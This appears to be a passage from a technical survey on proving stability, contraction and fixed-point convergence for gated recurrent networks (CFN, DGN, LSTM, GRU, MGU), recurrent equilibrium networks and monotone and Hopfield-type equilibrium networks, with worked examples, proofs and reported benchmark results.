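For a single unit with W_f = 0.5, R_i = 0.2, W_h = 1 and zero biases, the result depends on R_f as follows.

| R_f | f_max | ¼‖R_f‖ | ¼‖R_i‖ c_max | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | σ(1.4) = 0.802 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.90 |
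| 0.5 | σ(2.0) = 0.881 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 1.05 |

The unit with R_f = 0.2 passes. The unit with R_f = 0.5 fails, but this doesn't prove that it is unstable, because the condition is only sufficient. With one unit, we can compute the slope of the update with respect to h directly:

f (1 − tanh²h) + R_f f (1 − f) tanh h + R_i i (1 − i) c.

Over all states and inputs in [−2, 2], its size never exceeds about 0.79, whatever W_i is, so the unit that fails the condition is still a contraction. The condition overestimates because it combines the forget gate's most open value, at h = 2, with tanh's steepest slope, at h = 0, and the two can't occur together.

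Some of the excess comes from the factor 2 in front of W_f and W_h, which allows for inputs up to 2. Only deeper layers receive inputs that large. In a first layer with inputs between −1 and 1, the same proof works without the factor, and the unit with R_f = 0.5 then has ρ ≈ 0.98 and meets the condition.

### Removing the state from the gates

The *Decoupled-Gate Network* (DGN) of De Carli and colleagues is a CFN with R_f = R_i = 0. This removes the two terms of ρ that contain these matrices, leaving ρ = f_max < 1. The DGN is therefore incrementally ISS for all weights, so ordinary training can't break the guarantee.

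Two copies of a DGN layer that receive the same inputs compute the same gates and candidates at every step. They differ only in the term f tanh(h), where tanh never increases a difference and f shrinks it. In the CFN with two rest states, a larger state opened the input gate, which made the state larger still, and this loop kept the copies apart. A DGN layer has no such loop because its gates don't depend on its own state.

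This also means that the entries of a DGN layer's state never influence one another. They are combined only in the layer above, whose gates take them as inputs. De Carli and colleagues stack layers in this way to recover complex behaviour. A later section covers what fading memory rules out at any depth.

Stacking layers can slow the forgetting because, while the lower layers of two copies of the network still differ, they feed different inputs to the layers above. If two layers have the same rate ρ, the bound for the stack after k steps contains a term proportional to kρᵏ. At ρ = 0.9, this term grows until about step 9 and then shrinks.

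The network can forget very slowly, like the tanh unit whose weight was 0.9993. In a deeper layer, seven inputs with weights of about 0.43 are enough to make the largest row sum in f_max equal 6, which gives f_max = σ(6) = 0.9975. A difference between two copies then takes about 280 steps to halve and about 1,860 steps to fall to 1% of its original size. With a sample every 10 seconds, 280 steps take 47 minutes.

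The same figure weakens the bound on the effect of inputs, which contains the factor 1/(1 − f_max) ≈ 404. If the input difference e enters each step with a factor of 1, the bound allows the states to differ by about 4 when e = 0.01. That is the full width of [−2, 2], so the bound adds no information. Real gates are usually less open than f_max, so the network may forget much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

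A designer who needs the network to forget at a guaranteed rate can multiply the forget gate by a constant. If the gate is 0.95 σ(·), the proof for a DGN layer gives ρ ≤ 0.95 for all weights and inputs, so differences caused by the starting state halve within 14 steps. The network also loses useful information at that rate.

The fixed value of f_max assumes that inputs stay within a set range. De Carli and colleagues scale their inputs to [−1, 1] using only the training data, so later inputs can fall outside that range. Clipping the scaled inputs keeps them within it.

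### How the two networks did as plant models

De Carli and colleagues tested both networks on simulated plants. They report the *fit*,

100 × (1 − ‖y − ŷ‖/‖y − ȳ‖),

where y is the measured output over time, ŷ is the network's prediction and ȳ is the average of y. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0%.

The neutralisation reactor data consisted of 20 recordings, sampled every 10 seconds: 15 for training, four for choosing the weights and one for testing. With one layer of seven units, the CFN scored 96.1% and the DGN 95.6%. The comparison was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) of the same size, which scored 96.5%. Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019) had trained it with a stability penalty in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. Each network has only one score, from one recording, so differences this small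 don't show which network is better.

For the four tanks, the network had to predict one water level from two pump flows. It had three layers of seven units. De Carli and colleagues simulated 25,000 steps, added measurement noise with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and divided the data into ten blocks. They trained once for each of the 45 ways to pick eight blocks for training and two for validation, and tested on a separate run of 5,000 steps.

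| Network | Fit over the whole test | Fit without the first 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CFN | 94.03% ± 0.21 | 96.22% ± 0.19 |
| DGN | 92.55% ± 0.19 | 95.50% ± 0.22 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the 45 runs. They probably understate the uncertainty, because the runs share most of their training data and all of their test data.

The network doesn't know the tanks' starting state, and the two columns show how much this affects the fit. Since the fit uses the root of the summed squared errors, these scores imply that about 60% of the squared error falls in the first 25 of the 5,000 steps. The training loss ignored the first 25 steps of each sequence, so neither network was trained to recover quickly. After those steps, the CFN's lead over the DGN is half as large.

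De Carli and colleagues also quote a fit of 97.0% for a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network from *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*. They point out that this GRU was trained and tested on different data from the same system. That data contained less noise, and the GRU predicted two water levels instead of one, so the 97.0% doesn't show that the GRU is the better model.

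The trained CFNs consistently violated ρ < 1. Their ISS theorem still applies, but nobody has proved whether they forget their starting state. The DGN's fit was 0.5 points lower than the CFN's on the reactor and 1.5 points lower on the tanks, but its proof doesn't require checking the weights.

### Conditions for LSTM, GRU and Minimal Gated Unit networks

The more common gated networks feed the state into the candidate, so even ISS depends on their weights.

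An LSTM's state consists of two lists of values. The first, the *cell* s, is updated by s(k+1) = f s(k) + i c. The second is h(k+1) = o tanh(s(k+1)), where o is an *output gate*. The gates and the candidate c all depend on h. A GRU, as described in the previous section, averages its old state with a candidate: h(k+1) = z h(k) + (1 − z) c, with c = tanh(W_h u + R_h (f h) + b_h). A *Minimal Gated Unit* (MGU) network uses the same form of candidate, but a single gate f both scales h inside the candidate and weights the average: h(k+1) = (1 − f) h(k) + f c. It has about two thirds as many parameters as a GRU.

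Terzi and colleagues derived conditions for the LSTM, and Bonassi and colleagues did so for the GRU. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues extended the method to the MGU in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks* (2026). In the table, f_max, i_max, o_max and z_max are upper bounds on the gates, and c_max is an upper bound on the candidate. Each bound is computed from row sums, as in the CFN, using the input and state ranges of the given network. R_h, R_f, R_i, R_o and R_z are the matrices through which the state enters the candidate and the gates.

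| Network | Enough for ISS | Enough for incremental ISS |
|---|---|---|
| CFN | Any weights | f_max + ¼‖R_f‖ + ¼‖R_i‖ c_max < 1 |
| DGN | Any weights | Any weights |
| LSTM | f_max + o_max i_max ‖R_h‖ < 1 | f_max + α o_max + q < 1 + f_max q, and f_max q < 1 |
| GRU | f_max ‖R_h‖ < 1 | ‖R_h‖(f_max + ¼‖R_f‖) + ¼‖R_z‖(1 + c_max)/(1 − z_max) < 1 |
| MGU | f_max ‖R_h‖ < 1 | f_max + f_max² ‖R_h‖ + ¼‖R_f‖(f_max ‖R_h‖ + c_max + 1) < 1 |

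For the LSTM,

α = i_max ‖R_h‖ + ¼ c_max (‖R_i‖ + ‖R_f‖ i_max/(1 − f_max)) and q = ¼ s_max ‖R_o‖,

where s_max is the largest possible value of tanh(s). The LSTM conditions measure the R matrices in the Euclidean norm, while the others use row sums. The GRU and MGU conditions for incremental ISS assume that the state starts in [−1, 1].

Under all these conditions, longer memory requires tighter limits on the recurrent weights. If an LSTM's forget gate can reach 0.95, its ISS condition requires o_max i_max ‖R_h‖ to stay below 0.05. In a GRU whose update gate z can reach 0.99, dividing by 1 − z_max multiplies ‖R_z‖ by at least 25, so ‖R_z‖ must stay below 0.04.

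The conditions are also conservative, for the same reasons as in the CFN. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) traces the conservatism of the GRU conditions to worst-case norm bounds and global Lipschitz constants. For the LSTM, *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes the ISS condition of Terzi and colleagues by using a smaller invariant set. Limiting the size of the states limits how far the gates can open, which lowers the gates' bounds. Each further refinement of the set makes the condition easier to meet, provided that the state starts inside the smaller set.

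*Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives an input-to-state stability (ISS) bound for the LSTM. At each step, the starting state's contribution to the bound is multiplied by f_max + i_max ‖R_h‖, where ‖·‖ is the row-sum norm. A user can calculate from this factor how long the contribution takes to fade, which isn't possible from a bare statement of ISS.

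Terzi and colleagues used the incremental condition to build a self-correcting observer, a copy of the LSTM whose gates also receive the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, multiplied by adjustable gains. With all gains at zero, it is the plain copy described earlier, which already converges if the LSTM meets the condition. Their method searches for gains that make the worst-case error shrink faster. The proof assumes that the plant behaves exactly like the LSTM.

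### Penalties and projections

Standard training methods don't restrict the weights, so they can't enforce these inequalities by themselves. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss. Bonassi and colleagues calculated how far each GRU layer's weights were from meeting the incremental condition, and penalised any layer that didn't satisfy it by a margin of at least 0.05. They trained two GRUs on the four tanks, each with three layers of seven units, and used the penalty for only one of them.

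| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit | 97.05% | 97.21% |
| Passes through the data | 640 | 383 |
| Left side of the condition minus 1 | below −0.05 | above 3,000 |

The penalty barely changed the fit, but training took about two thirds longer. The value above 3,000 probably comes mostly from dividing by 1 − z_max, which approaches zero as the gate saturates. The value doesn't measure how unstable the network is.

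A penalty only discourages weights that violate the condition, so training can still end with them. Bonassi and colleagues therefore allowed training to stop only when every layer met the condition. De Carli and colleagues used a similar rule for the MGU, saving a set of weights only if it met the condition and had the lowest validation error so far.

They also found that a penalty alone was not enough for the MGU. Its usual starting weights, with forget-gate biases of 1 and orthogonal R_f and R_h, are far outside the permitted region. Each row of an orthogonal matrix has length 1, so the absolute values of its entries sum to at least 1. With the biases of 1, this gives f_max ≥ σ(2) = 0.88, ‖R_h‖ ≥ 1 and c_max ≥ tanh(1) = 0.76. The left side of the MGU condition, which must be below 1, is therefore at least 2.3 before training begins.

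One remedy is a *warm start*, which adjusts the initial weights until they meet the condition before training begins. The warm start took a few seconds. Another remedy is *projection*, which moves the weights back into a permitted set after each training step. The weights that meet the incremental condition do not form a convex set, and finding the nearest point in that set would take too long, so De Carli and colleagues instead projected R_h onto the matrices with ‖R_h‖ ≤ 0.99. Since f_max < 1, this guarantees ISS at every step of training. It doesn't guarantee incremental ISS, so they also kept the penalty.

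Each method was tested on the reactor with seven units and 30 random starts. Without a penalty, neither the MGU nor the GRU ever met its incremental condition. With the penalty, the MGU met its condition in a median of 80% of the passes through the data. A warm start raised this to 85%, and projection raised it to more than 90%. But projection also made the predictions much less accurate, probably because it requires ‖R_h‖ ≤ 0.99, which excludes many weights that the ISS condition would allow. If f_max is 0.8, for example, the ISS condition allows ‖R_h‖ up to 1.25.

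Every penalised run in this comparison produced weights that met the condition, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this. It stores the initial weights as its first "best" result, so a run that never meets the condition returns those initial weights. A later section describes how to recheck a condition on saved weights.

A penalty that works on one task may work badly on another. On the Silverbox data, from a real electronic circuit, De Carli and colleagues tried GRUs with one to three layers and 8 to 64 units per layer. The best penalised GRU had an error of 24.38 mV on the main test sequence, compared with 6.88 mV for an MGU with a penalty and a warm start. They didn't try a warm start for the GRU, so it's unclear whether the architecture or the training method caused the difference in error.

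### Turning free parameters into contracting weights

The DGN avoids penalties by dropping the connections that can violate the condition. *Direct parameterisation* keeps more of those connections and uses a formula to make the weights meet the condition, as w = tanh(v) did for the tanh unit.

The best-known example is the *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN), which connects a linear system to a set of activations:

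x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁ w(k) + B₂ u(k) + b_x,

v(k) = C₁ x(k) + D₁₁ w(k) + D₁₂ u(k) + b_v,

w(k) = σ(v(k)).

Here σ is any activation with a slope between 0 and 1, such as tanh, and the output is a linear function of x, w and u. If D₁₁ is not zero, w appears on both sides of its equation, so the network has to solve for it at every step. This makes that part of the network a fixed-point layer, which the next section covers.

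Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, and Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, both build on the REN. Shakib states its contraction condition as a matrix inequality. Let Δ denote the difference between two copies with the same input. The condition asks for a positive definite matrix P and a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that, for all Δx and Δw that are not both zero,

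‖AΔx + B₁Δw‖²_P < ᾱ² ‖Δx‖²_P − 2 Δwᵀ Λ (Δv − Δw),

where Δv = C₁Δx + D₁₁Δw, ‖x‖²_P = xᵀPx, and ᾱ ≤ 1 is a rate that the designer chooses.

The proof of contraction uses the fact that the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, so each entry of Δw lies between 0 and the matching entry of Δv. The product Δwᵀ Λ (Δv − Δw) is therefore never negative, and dropping it leaves ‖Δx(k+1)‖_P < ᾱ ‖Δx(k)‖_P whenever the copies differ.

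Once a network's weights are fixed, the condition is a linear matrix inequality in P and Λ. P defines how distance is measured and is trained along with the weights. The conditions for the CFN, GRU and MGU always use the row-sum norm, so a network that contracts only in another norm can fail them. Solving a matrix inequality at every training step is too slow for large networks, but direct parameterisation avoids this.

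The *robust recurrent deep network* (R2DN) of Barbara and colleagues sets D₁₁ to zero and replaces the activations with a feedforward network φ, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction. The free parameters for the linear part are the matrices X, Y, 𝓑 and C₁, which can take any values during training. The weights are then computed in three steps, where n is the number of state entries and ε > 0 is a small fixed constant.

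1. Form the 2n × 2n matrix H = XᵀX + εI + diag(C₁ᵀC₁, 𝓑𝓑ᵀ), where diag places the two blocks on the diagonal, and cut H into n × n blocks H₁₁, H₂₁ and H₂₂.
2. Set E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ), which is always invertible.
3. Set A = E⁻¹H₂₁ and B₁ = E⁻¹𝓑.

*Proof for one state and one neuron.* Let XᵀX + εI have diagonal entries a and d and off-diagonal entry m. Since this matrix is positive definite, m² < ad, so |m| < (a + d)/2. Also |𝓑C₁| ≤ (𝓑² + C₁²)/2. The Lipschitz constant of the update in x is at most

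|A| + |B₁C₁| = (|m| + |𝓑C₁|)/E, with E = ½(a + d + C₁² + 𝓑²),

and the numerator is smaller than E. So the constant is below 1.

For example, let X have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), let 𝓑 = C₁ = 1, and ignore ε. Then H₁₁ = 2, H₂₁ = 1 and H₂₂ = 3, so E = 2.5 and A = B₁ = 0.4. The Lipschitz constant is at most 0.8. If training raises 𝓑 and C₁ to 10, E grows to 101.5 and the bound on the Lipschitz constant rises to 0.995. The network still contracts, but perhaps very slowly, which is also the weakness of the DGN's guarantee.

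In higher dimensions, the same construction makes the linear part multiply the size of differences by a factor of less than 1 on the way from w to v. φ doesn't amplify them on the way from v back to w, so they shrink toward zero with repeated passes around the loop. Barbara and colleagues argue that keeping both factors this small restricts the network less than it seems to, because training can shift scale between φ and the linear part.

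In tests against RENs with similar numbers of parameters, R2DNs computed their outputs 14.5 to 45.7 times faster. The tasks were modelling the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft, estimating the state of a reaction-diffusion process, controlling a linear system, and classifying MNIST and CIFAR-10 images fed in pixel by pixel. On the aircraft data, a step took 12.6 microseconds instead of 283. Training was also up to about ten times faster.

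Accuracy was mostly similar. R2DN did slightly worse on the aircraft data and on CIFAR-10, and better at estimating the state of the reaction-diffusion process. The image results come from only three random starts per network, and all timings come from one graphics processor. The RENs in the comparison had a triangular D₁₁, which lets a program solve for w one entry at a time. Graphics processors are slow at such sequential work, so the speed gap may be smaller on an ordinary processor.

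P remains useful after training. Shakib showed how to shrink a trained REN to any smaller number of states without losing contraction. Choose a matrix V with n rows, one column for each state to keep, and linearly independent columns. Then replace A by WᵀAV, B₁ by WᵀB₁ and C₁ by C₁V, and treat the other weights that involve the state in the same way, with

Wᵀ = (VᵀPV)⁻¹VᵀP.

The smaller network meets the contraction condition with the same ᾱ for every such V. Its accuracy depends on V, and Shakib's algorithm for choosing V has not been proven to converge.

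Bounded inputs keep the state of a contracting REN or R2DN bounded, but the bound depends on the trained weights, and no fixed interval holds for all weights. Such a network is therefore not automatically bounded in the sense used here, and a designer who needs a fixed output range still has to add one of the output layers from the previous section.

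## Making an iterated network settle on a fixed point

With a constant input u, one step of an iterated network is

z(k+1) = σ(W z(k) + U u + b).

The result of an iterated network is a fixed point z*. The designer first has to decide how many fixed points the network should have. A classifier needs exactly one per input, so that its answer doesn't depend on the starting state. An associative memory needs several, because each stored item is a fixed point and the starting state selects one of them.

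### A weight norm below 1

The strictest condition for a single fixed point is also the easiest to check. In *Iterative Neural Networks with Bounded Weights*, Piotrowski and Rykaczewski (2019) consider a stack of layers whose output becomes its next input. Each activation is increasing, has slope at most 1 and is zero at zero, like tanh or the ReLU, max(0, s). If the product of the Euclidean norms of the layers' weight matrices is less than 1, one pass through the stack is a contraction. By the contraction mapping theorem, the stack then has exactly one fixed point, and every starting state converges to it. One layer's norm may exceed 1 if the others are small enough. For example, norms of 3 and 0.2 multiply to 0.6.

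If every layer's norm is at most ω < 1, the fixed point also satisfies

‖z*‖ ≤ ‖b‖/(1 − ω),

where z* and b collect the values and biases of all layers. Without biases, the fixed point is therefore 0. This affects where the input has to enter. A contraction forgets its starting state, so a network that receives its input only as a starting state gives the same answer to every input. In the update above, Uu enters at every step and acts as a bias that depends on the input.

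Piotrowski and Rykaczewski point out that their condition doesn't suit Hopfield networks, which store memories as separate fixed points.

### NAIS-Net

A residual network adds a correction to its state at each layer. Ciccone, Gallieri and colleagues (2018), in *NAIS-NET*, use the same weights for every correction and feed in the input each time:

z(k+1) = z(k) + h σ(A z(k) + B u + b), with z(0) = 0 and 0 < h ≤ 1.

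The state stops moving when the correction is zero. For tanh, the correction is zero only where Az + Bu + b = 0, so there is one fixed point, z* = −A⁻¹(Bu + b). For ReLU, a whole region of states can be fixed, because ReLU is zero for every negative argument. For one ReLU unit with A = −1, h = 1, b = 0 and Bu = 1, every z ≥ 1 is a fixed point. A state that starts at 0 reaches 1 in one step, and one that starts at 5 stays there. Ciccone and colleagues call these fixed points locally asymptotically stable, which normally means that nearby states converge to them. But in this example, a state moved from 5 to 5.1 stays at 5.1 instead of returning to 5. The output is still well defined, because the iteration always starts at 0.

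The stability condition requires the derivative of the update, I + hDA, to have a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue) below 1 wherever the activations are unsaturated. Here D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. In general, such a condition isn't enough to guarantee convergence, because the derivative changes from step to step. For example, the matrices [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]] both have spectral radius 0, but applying one after the other can make a vector four times longer.

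The fully connected version avoids this problem with a symmetric matrix, A = −RᵀR − εI, where ε is a small positive constant. During training, the algorithm rescales R so that the squared entries of RᵀR sum to at most (1 − 2ε)².

*Proof that tanh steps shrink distances.* Let P = −A, whose eigenvalues lie between ε and 1 − ε. In the norm √(zᵀPz), the step's derivative has the same size as I − hP^½DP^½. This matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the slopes of tanh are positive. The same norm works at every state.

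Convergence is slow where tanh saturates. With A = −1, h = 1, b = 0 and Bu = 100, the state increases by about 1 per step and takes about 100 steps to converge.

Apart from a constant term, z* is linear in u, so a tanh block that runs until it settles only computes a matrix multiplication and an addition. It has to stop early to compute anything nonlinear. A ReLU block can settle and still be nonlinear, because its limit is piecewise linear in the input.

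On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a single block run for 30 steps classified 97.28% of test images correctly. The best residual network in the comparison scored 96.69%. Ciccone and colleagues also tried a stable network that received the input only at the start. Its state converged to zero for every image, and it failed to learn.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, NAIS-Net reached 66.07% test accuracy, and a residual network with the same number of parameters reached 66.34%. The gap between training and test accuracy was 21 points for NAIS-Net and 31 for the residual network, because NAIS-Net fitted the training images less closely (86.9% against 97.4%). Each block ran for only ten steps, so these scores don't measure how well the network classifies from its fixed points.

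### Monotone operator equilibrium networks

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, replace the norm test with a condition that allows much larger weights. For some m > 0, it requires

zᵀ(I − W)z ≥ m‖z‖² for every z.

A single unit with W = −10 fails the norm test but passes this one, with m = 11.

*Proof that there is at most one fixed point.* Let Δz be the difference between two fixed points for the same input. As in the contraction proof for the REN, activation slopes between 0 and 1 give Δzᵀ(WΔz − Δz) ≥ 0. By the condition, the same quantity is at most −m‖Δz‖², so Δz = 0.

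With tanh, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point because the update is continuous and maps the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ into itself. For unbounded activations such as the ReLU, existence follows from monotone operator theory.

A network can satisfy the condition by design. Winston and Kolter show that W meets it exactly when

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

for some square matrices A and B, which training can choose freely. The part B − Bᵀ may be as large as we like, because zᵀ(B − Bᵀ)z is always zero.

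### A unique fixed point that plain iteration misses

Take two tanh units with no input or bias, z = tanh(Wz), and

W = [[0, −3], [3, 0]].

The norm of W is 3, so the norm test fails. But zᵀWz = −3z₁z₂ + 3z₂z₁ = 0, so the monotone condition holds with m = 1, and 0 is the only fixed point. Plain iteration from (0.1, 0) gives:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.100 | 0 | −0.703 | 0 | 0.994 | 0 | −0.995 |
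| z₂ | 0 | 0.291 | 0 | −0.971 | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |

The state ends up cycling through four points. The only fixed point is 0, and near it each step turns the state by 90 degrees and roughly triples its length, so no orbit that starts elsewhere settles.

Averaging the old and new states can help:

z ← (1 − α)z + α tanh(Wz).

Near 0, tanh(s) is close to s, so the update is close to multiplication by (1 − α)I + αW. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 − α ± 3αi, with squared size

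(1 − α)² + 9α² = 1 − 2α + 10α².

This is below 1 exactly when α < 0.2, so for those values the averaged iteration is locally stable at 0. The best choice is α = 0.1, which halves a small deviation in about 13 steps. The calculation doesn't cover starting states far from 0.

A claim that an equilibrium network "converges" requires checking that a fixed point exists, that it is unique, and that the solver in use finds it. Winston and Kolter's experiments show why the solver matters. They trained networks whose weights guaranteed a unique fixed point, but used Broyden's method, a general-purpose equation solver, to find it. Training diverged within the first few passes through the data, even with 300 solver steps per solution.

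### Solvers with a convergence proof

One solver with a proof is *forward-backward splitting*. It averages before applying the activation:

z ← p((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Uu + b)).

The function p depends on the activation and on α. For the ReLU, p is the ReLU itself. For tanh, y = p(s) solves (1 − α)y + α artanh(y) = s in each entry, so p equals tanh only when α = 1.

Applying p never increases the Euclidean distance between two points. The averaging step before it multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L², where L = ‖I − W‖. This factor is below 1 when α < 2m/L², so the iteration converges.

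In the example, m = 1 and L² = 10, so the limit is again 0.2. This time it guarantees convergence from every starting state. The proof doesn't apply to a program that averages after the tanh.

The limit can also tighten during training, so a step size that works at the start may fail later. Winston and Kolter observed that L grew as their networks trained. On a large network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), forward-backward splitting failed for α above 0.125.

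*Peaceman–Rachford splitting* converges for every α > 0. It carries a second vector v along with z, and each iteration has four steps:

1. r = 2z − v
2. y = (I + α(I − W))⁻¹(r + α(Uu + b))
3. v ← 2y − r
4. z ← p(v)

This solver requires a matrix inverse. For n units, computing it takes work proportional to n³, but the program can reuse it for all iterations and images until the weights change. The structure of convolutional layers makes the inverse faster to compute, and each pass then takes two to three times as long as an ordinary convolution. The choice of α still affects the speed, and the number of iterations rose during training as L grew. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) recommends a third solver, FISTA, for very large networks. It needs no inverse but often takes more iterations.

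The fixed point also reduces the memory needed for training, because Winston and Kolter can differentiate the fixed-point equation instead of storing every iterate. The effect of a weight on z* is (I − DW)⁻¹D times its direct effect on Wz* + Uu + b, where D holds the activation slopes at z*. The monotone condition guarantees that this inverse exists. The formula assumes that the solver has reached z*, so stopping early makes the gradient inexact too.

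### The sharp matrix conditions of 2026

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, study the same network in continuous time:

dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Uu + b).

It has the same fixed points as the iterated network. Simulating it with time step α gives the averaged iteration from the example, so a proof for the continuous network is a step towards a proof for that simple solver. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, their condition asks for a positive definite matrix P and a diagonal matrix Q with positive entries such that

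(P + WᵀQ) Q⁻¹ (P + QW) ⪯ 4(1 − c)P,

where M ⪯ N means that N − M has no negative eigenvalue. Any two trajectories with the same input then approach each other at rate c > 0 in the norm √(zᵀPz).

*Proof.* Let Δ be the difference between two states and s the difference between their activations. Half the squared distance changes at the rate −ΔᵀPΔ + sᵀPΔ. The slope limits give sᵀQ(WΔ − s) ≥ 0, so this rate is at most −ΔᵀPΔ + sᵀ(P + QW)Δ − sᵀQs. For any s, the last two terms sum to at most ¼Δᵀ(P + WᵀQ)Q⁻¹(P + QW)Δ. By the condition, this is at most (1 − c)ΔᵀPΔ, so the rate is at most −cΔᵀPΔ.

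After a change of variables, the condition is a linear matrix inequality, so a computer can check it in polynomial time, whereas testing contraction for every combination of slopes takes 2ⁿ matrix inequalities. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, the longer version of the work, Gokhale and colleagues explain that "sharp" means the tightest condition this kind of argument can give, so in general the condition is only sufficient. For symmetric W, however, it is exact. It holds whenever the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1, and no weaker condition could cover all the activations, because with a linear activation of slope 1 the network already fails to contract when that eigenvalue equals 1.

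The weights W = [[0, −w], [w, 0]], with w ≥ 0, show how much the conditions can differ. For P = I and Q = I/w, the new condition holds with c = 1 − w/2.

| Property | Values of w |
|---|---|
| Weight norm below 1 | w < 1 |
| Plain tanh iteration settles from every start | w ≤ 1 |
| Continuous network contracts in a fixed norm √(zᵀPz), for every allowed activation | w < 2 |
| Exactly one fixed point | All w |
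| Continuous tanh network settles from every start | All w |

Gokhale and colleagues prove that the case w = 4 can't contract in any such norm, and the same calculation rules out contraction for every w ≥ 2. The last row still holds, by a different argument. Let v = Wz and V = ln cosh v₁ + ln cosh v₂. Then dV/dt = −v₁ tanh v₁ − v₂ tanh v₂, which is negative except at v = 0. So at w = 3 the continuous network settles, even though the matrix condition fails and plain iteration cycles.

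Neither the new condition nor the monotone one implies the other. Only the monotone condition holds at w = 3, and only the new one holds for W = [[0, 3], [0, 0]]. In the latter network, the second unit receives no input from the first, so the network settles, but the monotone condition fails because zᵀWz = 3 exceeds ‖z‖² = 2 at z = (1, 1). The monotone condition guarantees a unique fixed point, but finding it requires a suitable solver. The new condition guarantees that the continuous network itself converges, and the averaged iteration then converges for any α below 2c/L², where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the right-hand side in the norm given by P.

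Gokhale and colleagues also turn the condition into a formula for the weights:

W = 2√(1 − c) Q^(−½) S P^½ − Q⁻¹P,

where S is any matrix with norm at most 1. For one unit with r = √(P/Q), this is W = 2√(1 − c)Sr − r². Completing the square shows that W never exceeds 1 − c, and a large r gives weights as negative as we like.

In the image classifiers, small feedforward networks compute P, Q, S and the bias from the input, so each image gets its own contracting W. With fixed weights, the fixed point is globally Lipschitz in the input, but letting W depend on the input allows functions that aren't. For example, z = ReLU(½ sin(u) z + u) has the solution z = u/(1 − ½ sin u) for u ≥ 0, whose steepest slopes grow without limit as u grows. The guarantee covers an input that stays constant while the network settles. If the input changes during the run, P and the norm it defines change too, so distances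 needn't keep shrinking.

The table gives test accuracies, with numbers of parameters in brackets. "Augmented" means that training also used altered copies of the images.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* | 98.2% | 71.6% | – |
| Winston and Kolter, one convolution | 99.1% (84,000) | 74.0% (172,000) | 82.0% (854,000) |
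| Winston and Kolter, several resolutions | 99.0% (81,000) | 72.0% (170,000) | 89.0% (1 million) |
| Gokhale and colleagues | 99.33% (89,000) | 78.27% (134,000) | 82.30% (134,000) |

With augmentation, the new network matches a monotone network with six times as many parameters. Gokhale and colleagues leave the 89.0% result out of their comparison, which is the best in the table but comes from a network more than seven times larger. They also changed both the condition on W and W's dependence on the input without testing each change alone, so we can't tell how much the sharper condition contributed. I would guess that the input-dependent weights account for most of the improvement.

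### Several fixed points and the energy argument

A memory must not contract, so its convergence proof has to work differently. It uses an *energy*, a number that falls whenever the state moves. John Hopfield made this argument well known in the 1980s. His continuous network is

dx/dt = −x + Wz + b, with z = tanh(x),

and W has to be symmetric, so that two units influence each other equally. Its energy is

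E(z) = −½zᵀWz − bᵀz + Σᵢ G(zᵢ), where G(s) is the integral of artanh from 0 to s.

The derivative of the energy E with respect to zᵢ is xᵢ − (Wz)ᵢ − bᵢ, which is −dxᵢ/dt. Hence dE/dt = −Σᵢ (1 − zᵢ²)(dxᵢ/dt)². This is negative unless every xᵢ has stopped, so the energy falls as long as any xᵢ is still changing.

The entries of z stay between −1 and 1, so E is bounded below, and the leak term −x keeps x bounded. Every trajectory therefore approaches the set of fixed points. If the fixed points are isolated, each trajectory converges to one of them.

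Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg proved a more general version in 1983, for networks of the form

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ(xᵢ)[rᵢ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ dⱼ(xⱼ)],

with positive aᵢ, symmetric cᵢⱼ and increasing dⱼ. Hopfield's network is the case aᵢ = 1, rᵢ(x) = −x + bᵢ, cᵢⱼ = −Wᵢⱼ and dⱼ = tanh. The more general form lets each unit have its own speed and its own kind of leak. The energy falls at the rate Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ′(dxᵢ/dt)²/aᵢ², where dᵢ′ is the slope of dᵢ. Where dᵢ is flat, xᵢ can move without lowering the energy, so flat activations need a separate argument. The proof also assumes that the trajectories stay bounded, which some choices of rᵢ don't ensure.

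### Two units that store one bit

Suppose two units excite each other with weight 2 and have no bias, so W = [[0, 2], [2, 0]]. In continuous time, the network has three fixed points, an unstable one at x = (0, 0) and stable ones at about (1.92, 1.92) and (−1.92, −1.92). The state goes to the positive fixed point if x₁ + x₂ starts positive, to the negative one if the sum starts negative, and to 0 only if x₁ = −x₂ at the start. The network therefore stores one bit. We can set the bit to positive by adding a bias of more than about 0.53 to both units, which removes the negative fixed point. Once the state has become positive, it stays positive after we remove the bias.

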